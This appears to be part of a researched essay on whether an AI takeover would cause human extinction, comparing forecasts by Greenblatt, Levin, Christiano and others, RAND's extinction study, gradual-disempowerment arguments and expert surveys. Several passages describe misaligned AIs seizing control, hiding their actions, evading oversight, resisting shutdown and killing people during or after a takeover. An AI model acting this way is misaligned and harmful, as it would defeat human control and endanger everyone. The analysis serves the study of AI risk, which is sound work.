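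Greenblatt thinks mass deaths are more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because at least one may be in a position to benefit from killing people. In an invented example, if ten AIs each had an independent 5% chance of being in that position, there would be a 40% chance that at least one was. A commenter doubted that the number of AIs matters much, arguing that almost any misaligned AI would benefit from killing nearly everyone unless it was powerful enough to ignore humanity. If each AI's chance were 90%, adding more AIs would make little difference.

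An AI might also kill many people and then lose. Greenblatt counts deaths from failed attempts that come before an eventual takeover, and notes that some measures could reduce these deaths even if they didn't prevent a takeover in the long run. But estimates that assume a takeover exclude deaths in scenarios where people defeat every rogue AI. For example, Greenblatt's 25% probability of extinction would be the same even if a misaligned AI killed a billion people before its defeat.

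### How hard it is to kill everyone

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

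The researchers tried to disprove this claim by examining nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate changes to the climate. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, but could not rule out extinction through a pandemic. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion that deliberately heating the planet was a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, although it was unclear how much an AI would contribute.

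Vermeer emphasises how hard it would be to reach the last survivors. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But he also warns that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity:

- the aim of causing extinction
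- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

They also concluded that extinction by any of the three methods was implausible unless someone intended it. That conclusion doesn't apply to industrial expansion, which could kill everyone as a side effect. The list of requirements also describes an AI that acts in secret while people still run the world. After a takeover, the AI would control the physical systems and have much less need to hide.

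The Existential Risk Observatory makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), arguing that those who take power by force seldom kill all their subjects. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period.

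The number of people who die before a surrender is a poor guide to how many the victor will kill afterwards. After the Netherlands surrendered, the German occupiers and their collaborators deported and murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

A commenter objected that the Observatory had changed the standard for judging RAND's study, which was deliberately limited to particular methods of extinction. The commenter asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The objection is a reasonable defence of the study, but it leaves open what would happen if an AI took control first and killed people later.

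Sceptical participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples may number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. An AI's likely rivals would be only a small part of humanity, so it would have little reason to hunt down people who could not threaten it.

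AISafety.info, an educational website, accepts much of this in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* An AI might well leave people in remote places alone as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilisation. But its industry could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and living somewhere remote would protect people much less from that than from a war.

If an AI kept control, survivors could also die out slowly. In a hypothetical case, a takeover leaves two million people in remote places, and worsening conditions halve their number every ten years. After 80 years about 7,800 remain, which is not extinction even by the tournament's definition. After 210 years, on average, less than one person remains, well within Greenblatt's limit of 300 years. The sceptics could therefore be right that humans will survive this century but wrong that a takeover would not cause extinction.

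However, an AI could leave the survivors alone for 300 years as easily as for one year if it had no reason to harm them and its industry stayed away from them.

### Almost nobody or almost everybody

John-Clark Levin, the critic who compared AI takeovers to airliner accidents, argues that an intermediate death toll is a narrow target. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin also gives two reasons that concern the struggle itself.

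He expects that people would mount a desperate resistance if they saw that an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans. They would either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. He argues that for billions to die only as a side effect of industry, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care about people just enough to choose a nonlethal takeover, but not enough to avoid killing billions afterwards.

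His other reason is that defences such as hospitals and armies can collapse suddenly. Deaths may then rise more than tenfold, and if the defences fail while the threat is growing exponentially, he sees no way to prevent total extermination.

Levin is right that it would be odd for an AI to risk defeat to spare people and then refuse a tiny delay for the same purpose. The reverse is much easier to explain. Suppose killing people would raise an AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, while protecting survivors would take one part in 60 billion of its resources. If the AI values human survival at anything between those two amounts, it would kill people during the struggle and spare the rest afterwards. That range spans nearly nine orders of magnitude. Greenblatt's distinction between takeover and expansion therefore gives a reason to expect some intermediate death tolls, if the AI stops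 killing when it no longer helps.

Levin's conclusion about collapsing defences holds only if the threat would kill everyone when nobody resisted it, or if the AI were determined to kill any survivors. When defences fail, deaths rise to whatever level the threat can cause unopposed, which need not be 100%. Medieval Europe had practically no effective medicine against the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of the population. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

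Levin's own probabilities are as follows:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% die | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

These figures do not assume a takeover, unlike Greenblatt's. Levin adds that if there is a takeover, the expected death toll is about 89%. His table gives that result if takeovers occur in exactly the 37% of futures where more than 1% of people die, and if intermediate death tolls average 50%:

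(29 + 0.5 × 8) / 37 ≈ 0.89

On this reading, the futures with few deaths are all ones in which no AI takes over, so no takeover is nearly bloodless. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were nearly bloodless takeovers, the expected death toll given a takeover would fall to about 70%. Some of the disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore about whether an AI could take control without killing many people, which the two-peaked shape of Levin's forecast doesn't settle.

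The number of deaths probably depends partly on whether AIs become able to take control before robots can run an industrial economy. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. An AI could do all of this and still depend on people to maintain its hardware, so if it took control long before robots could run an industrial economy, it would probably have to keep many people alive. Levin's forecast of extermination would be more plausible if capable robots came first.

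If governments and companies were gradually losing control but kept giving AIs more authority after serious incidents, that would be evidence against Levin's expectation that people would resist desperately. If different AIs repeatedly tried to take over, and each attempt killed many people before it failed, that would support Greenblatt's view that intermediate death tolls are common. Wars and hasty takeovers would both be less likely if AIs could reliably make and keep agreements with one another.

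## Would people without power go on living?

Andrew Critch, co-author of the taxonomy of omnicides, doubts that people could survive for long without power. In the discussion of his post *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he writes that, almost by definition, humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. If he is right, permanent disempowerment would eventually lead to extinction.

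A species can survive without power. Giant pandas have no power over humans, and they survive largely because humans like them. People might survive an AI takeover in the same way, or because the AI had no use for anything they needed. How long they survived would depend on the AI's goals and whether those goals changed.

### Five ways to live without power

| Condition of people | What the AI must want | What it must be able to do | How it might end |
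|---|---|---|---|
| Alone on Earth | Nothing that requires the Earth, or people's survival enough to keep its industry away | Build elsewhere and keep rivals off the planet | Some AI finds a use for the Earth |
| A small protected population | Some humans to exist, though not necessarily those alive now | Run a shelter for centuries and prevent inbreeding | An accident, or a substitute that the AI likes better |
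| Comfort under AI rule | People to live well | Provide for them and understand what is good for them | The AI's idea of a good life changes |
| Bare subsistence | People to exist, however they live | Limit what people use | The AI takes the rest |
| Lives worse than death | Something that makes people suffer | Keep people alive against their will | The AI gains nothing more from them |

An AI that placed no value on people could still leave them alone if it had no use for the Earth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, warns that a human economy and an AI economy on the same planet might conflict over energy, land and minerals, but makes an exception for an AI economy that operates entirely in space. However, the AI's first mines, factories and power stations would be on Earth, so people would survive only if it moved its industry into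 space before the planet became uninhabitable, and then did not block the Earth's sunlight.

A protected population would need far fewer resources, but it would depend on machines that people might be unable to repair. One fault in the air supply could kill everyone in a shelter. The AI could build several shelters, but it might not if it aimed only to preserve the species, since it could store human DNA and grow new people after an accident.

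A comfortable life requires the most concern from the AI. It would probably also last longest, because an AI that wanted people to live well would protect them from plagues, asteroids and other AIs. Sienicki and Sienicki would still count it as permanent disempowerment, however prosperous people were. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, similarly writes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that he does not consider life under the control of AI, or of a few unelected people, a good future even if everyone is materially well off.

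Comfortable people might also have too few children to replace themselves. A steady population requires about 2.1 children per woman. At 1.5, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. Eight billion people would shrink to about 280 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years, and to fewer than 5,000 after nearly 1,300 years. The decline would probably stop long before then, because groups that had more children would make up a growing share of the population.

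An AI would need an unusual motive to make people's lives worse than death. If it did this to extort someone, it would have no reason to continue once its threats stopped working. But an AI that valued beating hearts might keep people's bodies alive for as long as it existed, however much they suffered. Although that motive would make extinction very unlikely, it could produce one of the worst outcomes.

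### Whether survival must eventually end

There is a simple argument that all these conditions end in extinction. Extinction is permanent, so even a small annual chance of it, if it never fell, would eventually make it practically certain.

The argument fails if the annual chance of extinction falls quickly enough. Suppose it is 1% in each year of the first decade after a takeover, and halves every decade after that. People then have about a 90% chance of surviving the first decade, 95% for the second and 98% for the third. Multiplying the chances for all decades gives about an 82% chance that people survive indefinitely.

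An AI that had defeated its rivals and moved most of its industry into space might well become less dangerous over time. If it protected its goals from change, as Omohundro expected advanced AIs to do, it would also protect any goal of keeping people alive. The danger would fall more slowly, or not at all, if the AI kept replacing itself with versions that had slightly different goals, or if its industry on Earth kept growing. Survivors would therefore have better prospects under an AI that wanted them alive than under one that had not yet found a use for their land.

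### Lasting poverty

In her comment on the survival-story paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes how AIs could compete with people for resources until average human wellbeing is unacceptably low. She thinks this could be as bad as extinction and should be included in a list of existential threats.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would survive in lasting poverty. They see little reason for it if people and AIs coexist peacefully, or if people control the AIs, although people might spend so much on control that they had barely enough to live on. If AIs control people, Cappelen and colleagues think people would stay poor only if the AIs intended it. Competition for resources would not explain the poverty, because AIs with a reason to take all but what people need to survive would also have a reason to take the rest, and people would die.

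This is right about an AI that places no value on people and gains from every extra piece of land. But an AI might slightly prefer that people exist and have no preference about how they live. It would then give them only what they needed to stay alive and use everything else, so they would survive in poverty.

The reply also fails to account for changes in population. If a million people live on land that can just feed them and an AI takes half of it, hunger reduces the population to about 500,000, and the survivors again have just enough. If the AI takes 90%, about 100,000 people remain, still at subsistence. They die out only if it takes nearly all the land, and it might stop earlier because the remaining land is too cold, steep or remote to be worth using.

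People could become poor even without further competition. If an AI gave them a fixed area of land and they kept having children, the population could grow until there was barely enough food. Most people lived fairly close to subsistence for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, and humanity survived. Lasting poverty is therefore more plausible than Cappelen and colleagues suggest, though living on poor land would not protect anyone from an AI whose industry overheated the planet.

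### Unequal neighbours

A more hopeful argument is that many unequal parties live side by side despite conflicting aims. Humans could do far more to wipe out jellyfish, but swimming somewhere else is easier. They protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and they ignore most plankton. An AI might likewise cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability does not by itself make killing more likely, because it would also make avoiding people or working with them easier.

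That last point is correct, but humans have no use for most of the places where jellyfish and plankton live. Animals have fared much worse where people wanted their land or meat. Wild mammals now make up about 4% of the world's mammals by weight, while livestock make up about 60%. The moa, giant flightless birds of New Zealand, died out within about two centuries of people's arrival.

The US horse population fell by 85% between 1910 and 1960 as machines replaced horses in farming, transport and war, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. The economist Wassily Leontief warned that human workers might suffer a similar fate. The article notes that unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 peak and that median real wages have not fallen as he feared. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that AI might displace workers permanently, because it could do so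 many kinds of work that they would have no new jobs to move into.

The horses that remain survive mainly because people enjoy them, but they also still have no complete substitute, as Bostrom notes in a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted by the blog Afflictor. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, part of their book's online supplement, that even fewer real horses would remain if people could buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. They conclude that people would survive only if they stayed useful to the AI or it cared about them in particular, and they expect neither.

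The comparison with horses is better evidence for a steep fall in numbers than for extinction. It is also imperfect because people control how horses breed. Horse numbers could fall simply because owners stopped replacing their animals, but humans would go on having children unless the AI prevented it or took what they needed to live.

Cattle survive in large numbers because they are useful to people, but they don't live well. About 1.5 billion are alive today, many of them in factory farms, whereas the last known member of their wild ancestor species, the aurochs, died in Poland in 1627. Their usefulness will protect them only until something replaces beef and milk.

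Conquerors have often let people live because they wanted workers, taxpayers or soldiers. They have tended to be more dangerous when they wanted only land. British colonists in Tasmania wanted pasture for sheep and had convicts to do much of the work. Violence, disease and exile reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand in 1803 to 47 people at the government's settlement in 1847 and a small number elsewhere. Their descendants still form a community today.

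A reserve can also disappear when the stronger party finds a new use for it. In an 1868 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Sioux survived on other land, partly on government rations. If an AI's industry covered the whole Earth, people would have no other land to move to unless the AI provided some.

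Weaker groups have often survived because stronger ones needed them, feared them or could not easily replace them. An AI that had taken over and had capable robots would have none of these reasons to spare people. People's position would be more like that of pandas, which humans like, or plankton, whose habitat humans mostly leave alone.

### Losing power without a takeover

People could also lose power without any AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that people influence governments and companies by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments and companies need their work and cooperation. AI could weaken both kinds of influence:

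- In the economy, AIs replace workers and then the people who make business decisions.
- In culture, AIs produce much of what people read and watch, and can manipulate what they believe.
- In politics, a state that runs on AI labour no longer needs its citizens' cooperation, and democratic participation withers.

These changes reinforce one another. Wealthy AI companies can influence politics, for example, and a government that doesn't depend on its citizens has less reason to protect their incomes. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* warns that this could lead to extinction even if developers prevent AIs from seeking power or scheming against people.

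Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. In a hypothetical example, the economy becomes 10,000 times larger and people own only 0.01% of it. They would have very little influence, but their total income could still equal the whole world's today. People would be in danger if they lost their property or if machines bid up the price of land and energy far enough.

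People could lose property through law as well as force. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about robots that gain jobs and votes, some countries no longer allow people to own machines more intelligent than themselves. *Redistributive Policies* considers the possibility that AI ignores human property rights and takes all physical capital. The AI could then set people's incomes at any level, "potentially at zero".

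In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts decisive risks, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, with accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until something triggers its collapse. In her accumulative scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and manipulation and surveillance have destroyed public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

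Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years and still survive small shocks by borrowing from one another, so no early failure prompts stricter regulation. She argues that AIs of limited ability could weaken many connected institutions in the same way, so a technical plateau might not keep humanity safe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they would not call it a plateau if the AIs were powerful enough to cause extinction over hundreds of years. They add that AIs might accumulate power gradually and then kill everyone at once.

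Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that today's world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would kill the farmers and herders who depend least on electricity and trade. Her argument does not require their deaths, because she counts an irreversible collapse as an existential catastrophe. Such a collapse would probably also disable the AIs, which need power stations and chip factories, so survivors might not have to compete with machines for land.

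Critch's account leads more directly to extinction because the machines keep working. He expects automated industries to become able to sustain one another without people, and then to kill everyone through pollution, resource depletion or war. One commenter objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. The commenter thought the main difficulty would be getting them to agree that it was coming and on what to do about it, and that AI could help with both.

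Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, he says, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people would organise and resist. Barak also expects voters to force governments to respond to widespread economic hardship, as long as democracy survives. But he worries that AI could help an authoritarian government, because AI officials would not leak or resign when ordered to go after its opponents.

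This is a good reason to doubt that people would drift quietly into extinction, but resistance would work best early on, because a strike couldn't stop an economy run by robots. Resistance could also be dangerous, since Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI.

If people failed to stop the process, they would be in much the same position as the survivors of a takeover, except that there might be nobody in charge. A single AI ruler that slightly preferred people to live could limit its industry, but a thousand competing AI-run companies with the same preference might still overheat the planet, because any company that held back would lose business to the others.

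Laws could solve this problem if someone could enforce them. Critch wants industries that serve people, such as healthcare, to remain strong enough to defend such laws. When a commenter asked how these industries could do that without economic, political or military power, he agreed that they couldn't and said people must therefore keep some of that power.

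## Published estimates and what depends on them

Most published forecasts of extinction from AI are single numbers with no calculation shown. Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research are more useful because he gives a figure for each step of his estimate. Anyone who disagrees with one of his figures can replace it and recalculate.

### Greenblatt's estimate, line by line

Greenblatt considers three ways everyone might die if misaligned AIs take over: industrial expansion, hostile motives and the struggle for control. Industry accounts for most of his total, and he works out its share like this:

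1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive.
2. A slight motive fails about 20% of the time, for reasons such as impatience or an industrial race. Some AIs would have a much stronger motive, which lowers this to about 15%.
3. A motive therefore exists and works in about 72% of takeovers (0.85 × 0.85), leaving 28% in which nothing protects people.
4. Some AIs wouldn't want to expand quickly, so the chance that industry kills a large share of humanity is about 25%.
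5. The chance that industry kills literally everyone is 15%.

He doesn't explain the drop from 25% to 15%, which implies that four in ten of these disasters leave survivors. This seems hard to reconcile with his view that AIs with total power and no motive to spare people would end up killing everyone. He may be thinking of AIs that act on their concern for people too late, or that shelter only a few people.

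Greenblatt adds 4% for AIs that want to harm people. He gives the takeover itself a 5% chance of killing everyone, but only in the 85% of cases where industry doesn't. The total is

15% + 4% + (0.85 × 5%) ≈ 23%

which he rounds to about 25%. That is reasonable for guesses this rough.

He also expects about half of all people to die on average. If humanity survives, he thinks about 35% of people die, and this figure is consistent with his others. Leaving out the cases where everyone dies, his numbers imply that industry kills about 17% of people and the takeover about 21%. If the two are independent, they kill about 34% between them, and hostile motives add a little more. The overall average is then

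25% + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%

### Changing one assumption at a time

To see which of these guesses matter most, let *m* be the chance that the AIs have a motive to spare people, and *f* the chance that the motive fails. Greenblatt's figures then fit the formula

P(extinction from industry) = 0.54 × (1 − *m* × (1 − *f*))

Multiplying his 28% by 0.54 gives 15%. The 0.54 allows for both AIs that don't expand quickly and disasters that leave survivors. The table changes one input at a time, except in the last row, and the replacement values are only for illustration.

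| Input | Greenblatt's figure | Replacement | Extinction given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | 23% |
| AIs have at least a slight motive to spare people | 85% | 50% | 39% |
| AIs have at least a slight motive to spare people | 85% | 10% | 56% |
| The motive fails | 15% | 50% | 39% |
| Industry that kills a large share of people kills everyone | 60% | 100% | 33% |
| Hostile motives cause extinction | 4% | 20% | 39% |
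| The takeover itself kills everyone | 5% | 25% | 40% |
| Slight motive at 10%, and industry that kills many kills everyone | 85% and 60% | 10% and 100% | 87% |

Extinction becomes likelier than survival if the chance of a slight motive to spare people falls below about 24%. The reader of Greenblatt's notes who put this chance at 10–15% should expect extinction in 54–56% of takeovers, if they accept the other figures. No other estimate on the list could make extinction the likelier outcome so easily. The chance that the takeover itself kills everyone would have to rise from 5% to more than 36%, or the chance of extinction from hostile motives from 4% to more than 31%.

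However, even if no AI had any motive to spare people, the formula would give only 60%, because of the unexplained step from 25% to 15%. Someone who thinks industry would kill everyone whenever it killed a large share of people should consider extinction more likely than not unless the chance of a slight motive is above 61%. On that view, the reader's 10–15% gives an 84–87% chance of extinction.

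Near-certainty requires still stronger assumptions. If there is a 1% chance of a slight motive and no one survives any industrial disaster, the result is 94%. Most of the remaining 6% comes from takeovers by AIs that don't want to expand quickly.

The inputs are probably correlated. Someone who doubts that AIs would care about people at all should also doubt that they would hold back during a takeover, so people's estimates are likely to differ by more than changing one input at a time in the table suggests.

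### Other forecasters

Greenblatt has lowered his estimates considerably. In the 2023 discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He thought everyone would die in two-thirds of those cases, which implies a 33% chance of extinction given a takeover. When someone asked why the 50% was so high, he said he was now closer to a third. He later edited his comment to say perhaps 20%, which would put the chance of extinction at 20% or less.

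His 2025 figure of 25% is therefore partway back to his first one, though a change of definition may explain some of the rise. In 2023 he did not count an AI as killing people if it let them live out a normal lifespan but ended human civilisation after that. Under his 2025 definition, that outcome counts unless people freely choose it.

In a list of guesses published in 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points from AIs that humans build and 7 from AIs that those AIs build. He gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly "mess up" its future in the same period. That figure combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass deaths, and 15% for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia.

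He warned readers not to rely on these numbers. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he said he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another. He also said that by "most people" he meant more than half, and that he had been imprecise in treating this as nearly the same as extinction. His figures suggest that about half of takeovers would kill most people (11 in 22), but they don't include an estimate of how many would kill everyone.

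Other writers have made the numbers look more comparable than they are. In a passage about extinction risk, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46%, Yudkowsky at more than 95% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%. It warns that people define doom differently. But Christiano's estimate of the chance that most people die because of a takeover is less than a quarter of the 46%.

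Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his P(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A commenter on Christiano's guesses put the same two figures at 60% and 10%. They nearly agree about extinction by 2050, although the commenter's P(doom) is five times Buterin's. The 2050 deadline could explain part of the gap, since doom in 2045 might lead to extinction in 2055.

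Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. They don't assume a takeover, but if extinction comes about only through one, it must be at least as likely after a takeover as after somebody builds superintelligence. For example, if the chance of extinction is 95% once somebody builds it, the chance given a takeover is at least 95%.

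Some of their disagreement with Greenblatt may be over what counts as survival. In the 2023 thread, Soares said he was not arguing with high confidence that humanity would be denied a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He thinks most such futures would come after people had died. Greenblatt would count some of the same people as survivors, such as those who were willingly uploaded.

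The main forecasts are below. "None" means that the forecaster did not assume a takeover or the arrival of a particular kind of AI.

| Forecaster | Date | Condition | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Misaligned AIs take over | Every human dead within 300 years because of the takeover | 25% |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Misaligned AIs take over | Average share of living people who die | 50% |
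| Levin | 2026 | None | Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Levin | 2026 | None | Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Levin | 2026 | None | Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |
| Levin | 2026 | AI takeover | Average share of people who die | 89% |
| Christiano | 2023 | None | A takeover kills most people within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Christiano | 2023 | None | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
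| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Everyone dies | Nearly certain |

Levin's 29%, unlike Greenblatt's 25%, is not conditional on a takeover, so the two are not directly comparable. If Levin puts the chance of a takeover at 37%, as his 89% suggests, then 78% of takeovers (29 in 37) would end in extinction or a tiny remnant. That is about three times Greenblatt's figure, although Levin's category is broader.

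Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he saw about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years, and that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together, these views imply about a 9% chance that AI takes over within ten years and the takeover leads to human extinction.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys cover more people, but most of them combine extinction with disempowerment. In the largest, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They ran the survey in 2023 for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Participants received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

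- How likely are future AI advances to cause it? The median answer was 5%.
- How likely is it that humans' inability to control AI will cause it? The median was 10%.
- How likely are future AI advances to cause it within 100 years? The median was 5%.

The answer to the question about losing control of AI was twice as high as the answer to the general question. It should have been no higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered each version, but the groups were large, so the most likely explanation is that naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

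None of the three questions measures the probability of extinction alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, reports a mean of 14.4% for the question with the 100-year deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this figure an extinction risk, but the question also covered disempowerment, so a researcher who was certain that AI would rule over people but never kill them could have answered 100%.

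Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how these questions are framed. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers stated their concerns in their own words. After reading thousands of answers, the main analyst concluded that the researchers' worries were more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests.

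The two surveys are compatible, because people tend to answer an open question with what comes to mind first. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still think first of fake videos. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of participants thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list. The open answers are good evidence of researchers' priorities but weak evidence of the probability of extinction they would give if asked.

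Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave separate estimates for extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The median probability that AI would cause this by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. The last group had only 15 people, and the 95% confidence interval for its median was 1.9% to 14%.

Wording matters even more when people have no practice with small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was about one in 15 million, or roughly 750,000 times lower, when they answered with odds and were given examples of very unlikely events.

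In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to spend eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the 11 "concerned" participants' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The median among the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

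The institute counted only extinction and "unrecoverable collapse" as existential catastrophes. Collapse meant at least a million years in which either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. Greenblatt commented that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover, because he thinks the economy would usually boom under AI rule and that some people would live on. The institute had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but could not find a satisfactory test for an inescapable dystopia.

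The two groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked a broader question about a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median was 2450. They also disagreed about whether killing every person would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI.

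Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its newest panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. This question doesn't isolate extinction either. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

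### Who answered

Much of the variation between surveys comes from who took part.

| Group | Date | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 people by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 11 people concerned about AI risk | 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | Median 20% |
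| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Published 2026 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Mean 50.5% |
| 12 readers of the Effective Altruism Forum | 2025 | Mass loss of life, given artificial general intelligence | Median 15% |

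The Harvard audience's mean estimate was three times that of the AI researchers, who answered almost the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes this partly to self-selection, since people who attend an event about existential risk are likely to be worried already. The audience answered before the event, so the speakers had not influenced them. Small changes to the question and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed to the difference.

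The summit survey had an even more selective sample. It took place in February 2026, before a meeting for leaders in existential risk, and covers only the 59 respondents who let the organisers publish their answers. A critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views that represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. Even so, the answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

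One participant put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought full extinction was hard to bring about, and expected most of the risk to come from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. A third would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The median of 25% combines answers with these different meanings.

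The researchers' survey has a milder version of the problem. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues paid participants and told them little about the subject in advance. They found no sign that non-response had greatly affected the results. Only about a tenth of participants had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, perhaps because thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round of the survey in 2024, with results still to come.

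In small polls on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of 2025, readers chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The median estimate for the chance of disempowerment without mass deaths, given artificial general intelligence, was 15%, the same as for mass deaths. Counting disempowerment as doom could therefore roughly double a typical respondent's P(doom). Some of the polls had only five to seven responses, so they are more useful as an illustration of the confusion over what counts as doom than as a measure of opinion.

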